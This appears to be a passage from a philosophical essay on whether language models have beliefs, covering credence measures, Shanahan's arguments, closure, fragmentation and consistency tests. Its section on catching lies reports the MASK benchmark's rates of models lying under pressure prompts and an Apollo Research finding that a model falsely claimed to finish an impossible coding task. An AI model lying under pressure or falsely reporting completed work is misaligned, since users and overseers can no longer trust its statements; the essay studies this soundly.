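Suppose a model is asked, "Is it the case that the museum is closed on Mondays?" It gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 and other forms of assent 0.10, so $as(p)$ is 0.60. It gives "no" 0.12 and other forms of dissent 0.03, so $ds(p)$ is 0.15. The remaining 0.25 goes to evasive replies. The credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Counting only "yes" and "no" is rougher and gives 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.12), or about 0.81.

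Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that it is" so that they can ask separately whether the confidence a model expresses matches its credence. Raising the sampling temperature to 2 would lower the rougher figure from 0.81 to 0.67, but nobody would say that this had made the model less convinced about the museum. The definition therefore has to use the probabilities the model computes before any such adjustment.

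Agreeableness is a more serious problem. Suppose the same model, asked whether the museum is *not* closed on Mondays, assents and dissents with probability 0.40 each. Its credence in the negation is 0.50, and its credence in the original sentence is 0.80, so the two add up to 1.30. The definition permits this, and Hofweber and colleagues would count it against the model's rationality rather than against the definition. But training on human ratings may have made "yes" more likely after any question, in which case part of the 0.80 reflects a tendency to agree rather than a belief about the museum.

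The method also can't detect a lie. It measures what its inventors call *revealed* belief, the belief that shows in answers to questions, and they say it fails for models that have learned to answer contrary to what they believe.

### Shanahan on bare models and larger systems

An older and better-known argument against attributing beliefs to models is based on how they complete sentences. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers three prompts. "The first person to walk on the Moon was" gets "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" gets "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" gets "little star". A reader sees the first as a fact about the world, the second as a fact about a novel, and the third as a line from a rhyme. He argues that the model does the same task each time, finding words that are likely to come next. In his view, sentences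 that state facts are special to the people who ask and to those who wrote the training text, but not to the model.

He concludes that knowing which words follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would mean knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which doesn't express a thought. Saying that a model "contains" knowledge doesn't imply that it believes anything, since an encyclopedia also contains knowledge and has no beliefs.

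The comparison shows that predicting a word isn't *by itself* knowing a fact. Shanahan makes the stronger claim that the mechanisms inside the model, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to the truth of what it predicts. We would need experiments to find out whether a network handles well-attested facts, fiction and rhymes in the same way internally, because we can't tell from the output format they share. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just". They agree that engineers build and train models to predict tokens, but they point out that users wouldn't accept just any next token, and that to users a model is also a teller of jokes and a source of advice. This is fair, but it has little force against Shanahan on belief, since a printed joke book is also a source of jokes and has no beliefs.

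In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects the interpretation of his earlier work that models are "just" predictors and so can never have beliefs. His claim is about when the word "belief" is appropriate. The word applies primarily to creatures that find things out and change what they say and do as a result. For example, a person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look in and report back. A bare model only returns probabilities, so it does none of this. A chatbot built around the model at least behaves, so one can speak loosely of what it "thinks". Using the word "belief" requires fewer caveats with each addition to the system, such as images, web pages, code it can run or a robot's body.

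Shanahan's requirement doesn't apply to each belief separately. A system must be able to revise its beliefs in the light of evidence from the world before it can count as having any. People who have never been near Burundi can do that, so they can have beliefs about the country even if, like most people, they got them from text and never check them. Shanahan is also cautious about models connected to images or robots. A model that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the picture. In SayCan, an early system in which a language model suggested actions to a robot and a separate module judged which were feasible, he found the role of language too limited to justify much talk of what the robot understood.

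Shanahan disagrees with Hofweber and colleagues about fine-tuning. He imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump. A raw model might continue "Boris Frump is a" with praise or with an insult, and after training on human ratings it writes "a well-known politician". In his view, this is still a model of likely words, now skewed towards words that raters approve of. Hofweber and colleagues think the same procedure can turn a representation into a belief. The Frump example supports Shanahan, because the raters rewarded tact rather than truth, but it is weaker evidence about a case where they reward getting the capital of France right. The two sides would still disagree about that case, because Shanahan requires a system that can check its claims, Hofweber and colleagues require states whose function is to be true, and a system could meet either condition without the other.

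Systems have moved far up Shanahan's ladder since 2022. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends describing the deployed system, with its tools and sampling method, and not only its pretraining objective. It cites GeneGPT, a model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A museum assistant that opens the museum's website before it answers does something like looking into the pot, and its answer will change if the site has changed. But the revision lasts only as long as the text of that conversation, and the next visitor's assistant starts again from the same weights.

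### Do a model's outputs mean anything?

All of this assumes that the assistant's sentence means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. If they are right, the assistant hasn't asserted that the museum is closed, because it hasn't expressed any proposition.

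To support the premise about intentions, they imagine a woman called Sita who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that what she said is false, so her word "bat" meant the animal, even though anyone listening could reasonably have taken it to mean a cricket bat. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, since any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to determine which one a speaker is using. The intention needn't be conscious, as long as Sita's thought about the animal explains why she spoke as she did.

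To support the premise about models, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model converts text into numbered tokens, that "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the mammal or the sports equipment, and that nothing in training indicates to the model that its numbers stand for language. The claim about the vector is true only at the network's input. In the standard design, each later layer mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so the internal vector for "bat" after talk of caves differs from the one after talk of cricket. This removes one reason for thinking that models can't have intentions, though it doesn't prove that they have them.

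Several philosophers have replied that a speaker needs less than this to mean something by a word. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was in fact proved by Gödel. She knows nothing else about Peano, yet when she repeats the claim she says something false about Peano, because she took the name from people who use it for him. A model takes its words from the same community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Saul Kripke, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Since the name now refers to the aardvark, they argue, borrowing a meaning requires an intention to go on using the word as others do. But a model that continues text about Napoleon isn't giving the name a new referent, and it is not obvious that following the common use requires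 an intention, even though departing from it does.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to photocopiers, which produce meaningful pages without having intentions. One reply is that a photocopier preserves the meaning of a particular original, whereas a model composes new text from statistical patterns. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that if the people who wrote the training text had used the same words in the same patterns with entirely different meanings, training would have produced the same weights. Someone who sides with Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this. On their kind of view, two speakers with identical brains may mean different things by a word because they learned it in different communities, so two models with identical weights could also mean different things by it.

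On the sceptical view, a language model's text has only *ersatz* meaning. Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote it, choose the interpretation most useful to them, and often learn something true. This would explain how a visitor can use a meaningless sentence to plan a trip.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that models have no beliefs, since dogs have beliefs but produce no meaningful sentences. The argument also assumes that models lack the relevant attitudes, so using it to prove that they lack them is circular. And by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard, an inner state that represented the museum as closed and explained why the assistant wrote the sentence would provide much of what is needed for the intention they say is missing.

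### Catching a model in a lie

To accuse someone of lying, one needs to know what they believe as well as what they said. A clerk who gives the wrong closing day has lied only if he knew it was wrong; otherwise he made a mistake. The same is true of a model, but the Minimal Assent Connection takes a model's answers at face value, so it can't be used to distinguish its lies from its mistakes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to find out what a model believes by asking it about the same thing under different conditions.

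Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, most of which work as follows. The researchers take a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement for a client whom the truth would embarrass. Separately, they ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two related questions if the answer is a plain yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Otherwise, they treat the model as having no belief on the matter. Another language model then extracts what each response claims. A statement under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, but an evasive statement doesn't. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic verdict agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

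The table gives results for some of the 30 models tested. The "neither" column is what remains after the lies and the explicitly honest answers, and "accuracy" is how often the model's belief was true.

| Model | Lies | Explicitly honest | Neither (evasive or no belief) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 20.8% | 25.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
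| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

These figures come from a single run of each pressure prompt. When the researchers ran each prompt ten times and counted a lie in any run, GPT-4o's lying rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

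The last row of the table is a reason for caution about linking honesty to model size. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, rarely lied, but it also rarely had a stable answer to contradict. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks on their neutral answers more often, and they take this as support for the view that models have beliefs worth studying. It also means that larger models have more opportunities to lie. When the researchers left out the cases without a belief, the link between size and dishonesty weakened but remained, except in the version with ten runs, where it disappeared.

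MASK counts a model's stable answer under neutral conditions as its belief, so it compares one assertion with others. It makes sense to treat a person's neutral answer as sincere, because a witness with nothing to gain has no motive to deceive. But a model's neutral answer is also a product of training. A model trained to repeat a falsehood whenever anyone asks politely would pass MASK's checks and count as believing it. In one of the six kinds of example, the researchers put the facts in the developer's instructions and assume that the model accepts them, without eliciting a belief.

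Another possibility is that the model is acting. Many of the pressure prompts give it a role, and an actor's lines aren't lies. Ren and colleagues define lying as requiring an intention to mislead, but they don't test for that intention. They instead build it into the scenarios, where the text could plausibly deceive someone. After GPT-4o had responded to the pressure prompts, they asked it, outside the role, whether its statement had been true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the clearly honest or dishonest cases. The model can therefore usually say afterwards that the statement was false, which rules out plain ignorance in most of these cases. But an actor could say the same about a false line, so the check doesn't rule out acting. It also leaves open whether the assistant or a character it plays would hold the belief.

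Later models do much better on the benchmark's headline score, the share of responses that are not lies. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 72% and its successor Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning switched on, about 95%. The forum post *smarter models lie less* criticizes the test for nearing its ceiling and for rewarding models that become evasive or inconsistent. This matters here because a model with no stable beliefs would score 100%. Scale Labs put evasions and missing beliefs at roughly 25 to 35% of responses, so a model that scores 95% may be explicitly honest in only 60 to 70% of cases. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reply on the team's behalf defended counting evasions as not lying, on the grounds that a model that always evades has told no lies.

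Progress hasn't been steady on other tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, the model claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. The report calls this lying, but the false claim was merely careless unless the model had registered that the code didn't work, for example by reading an error message, and wrote "done" anyway.

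## Believing what follows from a sentence

Someone who believes that the museum is closed on Mondays, and that the special exhibition is inside it, should not expect to see the exhibition next Monday. The museum assistant might draw this consequence when asked one way and miss it when asked another. It might answer no when a visitor asks, "Is the museum open next Monday, so that I can see the exhibition?" but yes when another visitor asks, "Can I catch the exhibition next Monday?" Whether this assistant believes that the museum is closed on Mondays depends partly on how many consequences a believer has to draw.

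### Why full closure is too strong

The most demanding answer is that believers believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Philosophers call this *closure under entailment*. Some propositions entail another, $q$, if $q$ cannot be false while they are all true. Writing $B$ for "the person believes that", closure is the condition:

$$\text{If } B(p_1), \dots, B(p_n) \text{ and } p_1, \dots, p_n \text{ entail } q, \text{ then } B(q)$$

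Nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. The rules of arithmetic that most adults accept entail that 9,991 is not prime, but few adults have any belief about it until they try some divisions and find that it is 97 × 103. Mathematicians accept a handful of axioms and spend careers finding out what follows from them. Robert Stalnaker gave the example of William III, who believed in 1700 that England could avoid war with France. It follows that England could avoid *nuclear* war with France, but William had no concept of a nuclear weapon. If people did believe everything that follows from their beliefs, anyone who believed a contradiction would believe every proposition, because in standard logic a contradiction entails them all.

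Limiting closure to obvious consequences doesn't help, because a proof is a chain of obvious steps. If people believed every obvious consequence of whatever they believed, they would believe the second line of a proof because they believed the first, then the third, and eventually the theorem. The limit has to be on how much someone can derive in a short time, which brings back the vague notion of swift derivation used in the definition of implicit belief.

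Gilbert Harman pointed out that people have good reason to ignore even easy consequences of their beliefs. "The museum is closed on Mondays" entails "The museum is closed on Mondays or the moon is made of cheese", and a mind that stored every such consequence would fill with clutter. A consequence can also give someone reason to give up the original belief. A visitor works out that her friend can't have been inside the museum last Monday, remembers the photographs her friend took there that day, and stops believing that it closes on Mondays.

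Nick Zangwill replaces "does" with "should" in the condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that it is part of the nature of belief that someone who believes $p$, and believes that $p$ implies $q$, *should* believe $q$. People can break this rule and still have beliefs, so the assistant that gave two answers might believe that the museum is closed but have made a mistake.

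### The preface problem

Even the weaker rule has trouble when there are many premises. In 1965, David Makinson described an author who has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. In the preface, she apologises for the errors that surely remain. She therefore believes each claim and also believes that at least one of them is false, so her beliefs can't all be true. Yet she seems more reasonable than an author who says his book has no errors.

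Suppose the book makes 100 claims, and she has a credence of 0.99 in each. Suppose also that the claims are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another any more likely. Her credence that they are all true should then be:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Her credence that the book contains an error should therefore be about 0.63. An error becomes more likely than not once the book has 69 independent claims. If all 100 claims instead came from the same archive and were either all true or all false, her credence in the whole book could be as high as 0.99.

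Closure would require the author to believe that everything in her book is true, even though her credence in that is only 0.37. Anyone who thinks belief is credence above some high threshold will therefore reject closure, because each claim passes the threshold but their conjunction doesn't. Others keep her beliefs consistent by saying that she should think an error likely without outright believing that there is one, much as Lottie treated her lottery ticket. That removes the contradiction but gives her no reason to believe the book is free of errors.

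The preface problem doesn't excuse the museum assistant, however. If someone's credences obey the laws of probability, their doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument is never greater than their doubts about its premises added together:

$$1 - cr(q) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - cr(p_i)\bigr)$$

To conclude that the visitor can't see the exhibition next Monday, the assistant needs three premises: the museum is closed on Mondays, the exhibition is inside, and there is no special opening. If its credence in each premise is 0.99, its credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.97. Small doubts add up to a large one only when there are many of them, so it is still reasonable to expect a believer to draw consequences from a few well-supported premises.

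### Availability for inference

One way to weaken closure is to ask which consequences a belief *could* help someone draw. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that, given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can play a part in an inference to almost any other. He contrasts them with *subdoxastic* states, which store information and help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

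His main example is grammar. Native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing why. Suppose the mechanism behind these judgements stores a rule, $r$, and a speaker comes to believe that if $r$ is correct, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She doesn't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, even though $r$ is stored in her head, whereas a linguist who *believed* $r$ probably would. The stored rule affects almost nothing except how she understands and judges sentences.

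Stich also uses an experiment by E. H. Hess, in which men looked at two photographs of a young woman that were identical except that one had been retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but most couldn't point to any difference between the two. They had registered the size of the pupils without being aware of it. If a man in this state also noticed that her earlobes were larger, he would be unlikely to conclude that several of her features were larger. He might conclude this if he believed that her pupils were larger. Stich thinks people are reluctant to call such states beliefs partly because the states don't combine with beliefs to produce new ones in this way, and partly because people normally have conscious access to what they believe.

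To apply the condition to the assistant, a tester could tell it, "If the museum is closed on Mondays, Petra has lost her bet," and ask whether Petra has lost. This is a better test than asking whether the museum café is open on Monday, because a model could answer that from the familiar association between closed museums and closed cafés. Hardly any text connects a museum's closing day with Petra. The tester also must not state the closing day as a fact in the conversation, since the model could then take it from the text, and the test wouldn't show whether a *stored* state was available.

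Stich accepts that people don't draw every logically possible inference, so a single failure with the word "catch" is weak evidence against belief. If the assistant used the closing day only when a question mentioned opening hours, its stored state would be more like the grammar rule than like a belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* objects that human mental states are also imperfectly integrated, and recommends tying belief to action instead. This is a good objection to a sharp boundary between beliefs and other stored states, but a large difference in degree can still matter, and even a poorly integrated belief has many more uses than a stored rule of grammar.

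### Holism

Donald Davidson applied the requirement to a believer's beliefs as a whole. He imagined an interpreter who meets a being with an unfamiliar language and can observe only its behaviour. She can't work out what its sentences mean without assuming something about what it believes, so she has to assume that it is right about most things around it and mostly reasons sensibly. For Davidson, a being has beliefs only if such an interpreter could succeed. Each belief therefore exists only as part of a largely rational pattern of beliefs, a view known as *holism*.

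What someone believes may also depend on their other beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ani and Sanjay both say that salmon are fish. But Ani thinks that a "fish" is any animal on Earth in regular contact with Martians, and that the only such animals are salmon, whales, leopards and banana slugs. She and Sanjay use the same sentence but don't share a belief. Similarly, an assistant that called the museum closed but also said that closed museums sell tickets and let people in would not believe that the museum is *closed*. A problem for this view, called holism, is that if every nearby belief affects the content of a belief, two people will rarely believe exactly the same thing.

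A holist can treat the assistant's two answers as a believer's mistake, as long as most of its other answers fit together. If mismatches like this turned up everywhere, the holist would conclude that it had no beliefs. On a more charitable interpretation, the assistant took "Can I catch the exhibition?" to mean "Will it still be running?" and answered that question correctly. Follow-up questions might show which interpretation is better. If both fit everything the assistant does or would do, Davidson would say there is no fact about which one is right.

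### Fragmentation

David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different parts of this inconsistent set on different occasions, and corrected it when he finally put all three beliefs together. On Lewis's view, his beliefs had been in separate fragments, each of them consistent, so he didn't believe the conjunction of all three or everything that follows from it.

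Stalnaker came to a similar view from his theory of content. He identifies what a person believes with a set of possible worlds, or ways things could be. If someone had a single belief state, made up of all the worlds they hadn't ruled out, they would believe whatever is true in all of those worlds, and so everything that follows from their beliefs. With two belief states, a person can believe $p$ in one and "if $p$ then $q$" in the other without believing $q$ in either. They infer $q$ by combining the two states.

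Fragmentation doesn't explain ignorance of mathematics. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so on Stalnaker's theory, even someone in a fragmented state of mind should believe them all. He replies that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, so someone who believes that 9,991 is not prime believes that the sentence "9,991 is not prime" expresses a truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers have followed him.

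Andy Egan argues that fragmentation can be an advantage because, if some of the ways a mind forms beliefs are unreliable, keeping their results apart stops one mistake from spreading everywhere. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a mind by listing which information is available for which purpose. Many English speakers can't think of a word that ends in "mt", but immediately agree that "dreamt" does. They can use the information to check a word but not to find one. Kate's blank mind in the exam also fits this description, since she had the date but couldn't recall it when she needed it.

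This would mean that the assistant can use the closing day to answer questions about opening hours but not questions about exhibitions. Whether it believes that the museum is closed on Mondays would then depend on the task. But one can explain away any failure by adding another fragment, and with a separate fragment for every wording, the "mind" would be a list of questions and answers. The explanation is useful only if a few fragments predict many new answers, for instance that the assistant will also fail when visitors ask about guided tours or concerts without mentioning opening hours.

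### Irrational or arational

The assistant's two answers are irrational only if the demands of rationality apply to the assistant. Otherwise it is arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational, like a toaster. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the demand for consistency applies to models fine-tuned for truthfulness, because these models aim at truth.

The same reasoning covers credences. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by James Joyce about the Brier score, which measures how far credences are from the truth. To calculate it, one counts a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, squares the distance between each credence and the right number, and adds up the squares. Lower scores are better. Take the earlier example of a model with a credence of 0.80 that the museum is closed on Mondays and 0.50 that it isn't. These add up to 1.30 when they should add up to 1. Lowering each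 by 0.15 gives 0.65 and 0.35, and the scores are:

| Credences (closed, not closed) | Score if it is closed | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.290 | 0.890 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whichever way things turn out. Joyce proved that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that is more accurate in this way, so anyone who wants to be accurate has a reason to be coherent.

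Incoherent credences also lead to bad bets. At a credence of 0.80 that the museum is closed on Mondays, the model should be willing to pay $0.80 for a ticket worth $1 if it is. At a credence of 0.50 that the museum isn't closed, it should be willing to pay $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it isn't. It would spend $1.30 on the two tickets and get back $1 either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that anything that works by predicting the next word must make incoherent probabilistic predictions, which leave it open to Dutch books. This would keep models from being *ideally* rational, but since people aren't ideally rational either, it wouldn't show that models have no beliefs or that coherence norms don't apply to them.

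Explaining why a particular model contradicts itself is harder. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model is subject to two demands, to be truthful and to match its training text. If that text contains contradictions, the model may contradict itself because it is matching the text, and so fail to be truthful. To separate the two demands, researchers would have to train a model on text whose consistency they controlled. Checking ordinary text for consistency is extremely difficult, because even 100 yes-or-no claims have about $10^{30}$ combinations of true and false. Shortcuts often work, but nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

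These norms concern beliefs held at one time. Hofweber and colleagues don't think that norms for *changing* beliefs apply to present language models, because it isn't clear what would count as a model's evidence. When developers retrain a model to correct an error, the change comes from outside the model. Grace Helton holds that having beliefs requires the capacity to update them rationally. If both are right, these models have no beliefs, so coherence norms don't apply to them either.

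### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, use the demand for rationality to argue that ChatGPT doesn't think at all:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

If both premises are true, so is the conclusion, because nothing can be both rational and not rational. The premises use definitions from *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026). A thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it arrives at.

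The first premise allows for ordinary human bias. To support it, Stoljar and Zhang imagine a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence, and say it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker. But this supports only the claim that a thinker gets *some* inferences right. A system that was right a third of the time would fail their definition of rationality, even though it sometimes responded correctly to its evidence.

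Their reason for the second premise could close this gap, because it would apply to every inference ChatGPT makes about the world. They hold that if ChatGPT had beliefs to reason from, these would be about patterns of words. It would infer that the museum is closed on Mondays from something like "'Mondays' often follows 'The museum is closed on'", and a fact about words doesn't support a conclusion about a museum. ChatGPT might also draw correct conclusions about words, but then it would be thinking only about words.

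This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, facts about words can be evidence about the world. Someone who finds the sentence "The museum closes on Mondays" in ten guidebooks has good reason to believe it, provided that guidebooks are usually accurate. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that ChatGPT would need some grounds for trusting its texts. Second, the reasoning assumes that a system trained to predict words could have starting beliefs only about words. But brains work by passing signals between neurons, and most people have no beliefs about neurons.

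Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise. They argue that a bad inference is still an inference and that making inferences is thinking, so an irrational system must be a thinker. A teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's work doesn't conclude that the pupil wasn't reasoning. Gottlieb and colleagues defend their view on several theories of inference. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, for example, hold that an inference follows a rule built into the mind that depends only on the structure of the thoughts. A bad rule might take a thinker from "If it rained, the ground is wet" and "The ground is wet" to "It rained", although a sprinkler might have wetted the ground. On Cameron Buckner's theory, a lioness makes an inference when she attacks a giraffe in a riverbed because giraffes got stuck in the sand there before. She has still made an inference if the sand is too thin this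 time and she gets kicked.

These examples show that thinkers can make mistakes, which Stoljar and Zhang accept, but not that a thinker could make *only* mistakes. Holists will deny that such a thinker is possible, because on their view the pupil's faulty step counts as reasoning only against a background of better reasoning. Anyone who defines inference as following an inner rule can allow a thinker whose rules are all bad. The dispute over the first premise is therefore partly between interpretationist and representationalist theories of mind.

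### Association and belief

Although they reject the argument, Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that language models make inferences. They suggest that if models think at all, they think only by *association*, where one thought brings up another because the two are linked, as "Paris" makes people think of France. Associative thinking would be arational, since a link between two thoughts is neither a good nor a bad inference.

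They test whether a step from one thought to the next is associative by asking what can change it. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel nauseated at the smell for years. Learning that the fish had been poisoned doesn't help, because reasons don't affect the association. It can be changed by *extinction*, in which the paired things stop occurring together, as when a dog stops salivating at a bell that keeps ringing without food. It can also be changed by *counterconditioning*, in which the old link acquires the opposite value, as when a dog that gets a shock at the edge of the yard stops trying to leave. If only these methods can directly change a mental step, it is probably associative.

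Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways of changing a language model:

- **More pretraining** is extinction. A model that always follows "sleep" with "furiously" will stop after seeing enough text in which other words follow.
- **Fine-tuning on human ratings** is counterconditioning. Low scores teach a model not to tell users that they have asked a stupid question.
- **Changing the temperature** affects the output without acting on any particular step, rather like putting electrodes in someone's brain.
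- **Chatting** looks most like giving reasons, but the weights stay fixed during a conversation. Responding to a reason requires believing it, and they take a model's beliefs, if it has any, to depend on its weights.

The last step is the weakest, because Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts alongside long-term beliefs, and a passing judgement needn't change the weights. People with severe amnesia can follow an argument and change their minds during a conversation, even if they remember none of it the next day. A model's internal activations also change with every message. If a visitor writes that the museum now closes on Tuesdays and the assistant corrects its advice, the assistant may be responding to a reason, even if the correction lasts only as long as the conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that models seem to learn from examples in a prompt. Given that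 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9, which doesn't look much like association.

Even if all of a model's thinking were associative, it might still have thin beliefs. A link between the concepts *museum* and *closed* isn't enough for a belief, because it doesn't represent the museum *as* closed. But Gottlieb and colleagues' claim is about the steps between thoughts, and they allow that associations could connect whole propositions. A model could then store "the museum is closed on Mondays" as true, and this could trigger "the exhibition can't be seen on Monday" because the two had often occurred together. The model would have a thin belief, but it wouldn't have inferred the consequence, so it would lack a thick belief and fail Stich's condition.

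Philosophers disagree about whether this should count as belief. Fred Dretske thought associative learning was part of how a system comes to have beliefs. Tamar Gendler uses the word *alief* for automatic, arational responses that conflict with what people believe, such as a person's fear on a glass walkway she knows is safe. Buckner doesn't draw a sharp line between association and inference. Coherence norms could still apply to an associative model's beliefs, because they concern whether the beliefs fit together, regardless of how the model moves between them.

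Petra's bet is a hard case for the associative account. Nothing in the training text links the museum's closing day to Petra, so no stored association could explain why the assistant concludes that she has lost. The assistant might instead have learned a general pattern, in which "if this, then that" together with "this" leads to "that", whatever the subject. A pattern that depends only on the form of the sentences is close to a rule of inference in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense. If the assistant could apply it across many wordings, we would have little reason to call its thinking merely associative.

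## Tests of whether a model's answers agree with one another

The question about Petra's bet tests one inference from one stored fact. Researchers use *consistency tests* to find out how well a model's answers fit together more generally. They ask about the same proposition in several ways, or about several connected propositions, and compare the answers. If a model says both that the museum is closed on Mondays and that it isn't, researchers can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing when the museum is really closed.

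The table lists six kinds of test, starting with the least demanding.

| Test | A failure about the museum | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Yes to "Is it closed on Mondays?", no to "Is Monday its closing day?" | The answer depends on the words, not on a stored proposition. | The second question may imply that Monday is the *only* closing day. |
| Negation | Yes to "Is it closed on Mondays?" and yes to "Is it not closed on Mondays?" | The model responds to the topic and ignores "not". | The model tends to say yes, and "yes" is ambiguous after a negative question. |
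| Reversal | Names the closing day when given the museum, but not the museum when given the day | The model can retrieve the fact in one direction only. | Other museums also close on Mondays, so another name may be correct. |
| Implication | Says it is closed on Mondays, but that visitors can see the exhibition on Monday | The model does not use the fact in inference. | The model may not accept that the exhibition is inside. |
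| Probability | Credences of 0.80 that it is closed and 0.50 that it isn't | The model has no single degree of belief. | The model may be bad at putting confidence into numbers. |
| Challenge | Drops its answer when the visitor writes "Are you sure?" | The model was not committed to the answer. | The model may take the question as a hint that it was wrong. |

Chance could also explain a failure on any of these tests, because assistants choose their words partly at random. Researchers have to measure this variation before they attribute a failure to anything else. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, set the temperature to 0, which should remove nearly all the randomness, and still got different answers to about 1% of questions.

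### Wording, negation and direction

Early models often failed even the easy tests. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, summarise two of the first studies. In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that pretrained models failed to distinguish factual statements from their negations. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that such models contradicted their factual predictions when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. A model that completes both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly" has learned only to associate birds with flying.

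Rewording a question now changes models' answers less than it used to, at least on plain facts. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Moore and colleagues, who reworded questions, translated them and changed their format. The models were reasonably consistent on simple factual topics and less so on controversial ones. It is unclear how much the inconsistency on controversial topics counts against the models, because rewording a controversial question can change what it is about. Many people would give different answers to "Should the state permit euthanasia?" and "Should doctors help dying patients who ask for it?"

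Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that ran from B to A, which they called the *reversal curse*. For example, a model may name a piece of music when given its composer but fail to name the composer when given the piece. The models could reverse a sentence that appeared in the conversation, so their difficulty was in retrieving the fact from their weights, not in the logic. This looks more like fragmentation, as in Elga and Rayo's example of "dreamt", than a lack of belief. A model with a search tool can now look up the missing name, but this doesn't make the stored fact more accessible.

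### What follows from an answer

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) gives a simple case of implication. A model that accepts that Paris is in France and that France is in Europe should also accept that Paris is in a European country. The paper points out that the implication holds only given the rest of what the model takes to be true. A tester therefore has to ask about the premises too. If the model denies that France is in Europe, it can reject the conclusion without contradicting itself.

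In 2021, Kassner and other colleagues tried to repair such contradictions without changing a model's weights, using a system called BeliefBank. It stored the model's yes-or-no answers in a separate memory, where a program checked for clashes and resolved them by changing some of the answers. The system also added relevant earlier answers to the prompts for new questions. The answers became more consistent and more accurate.

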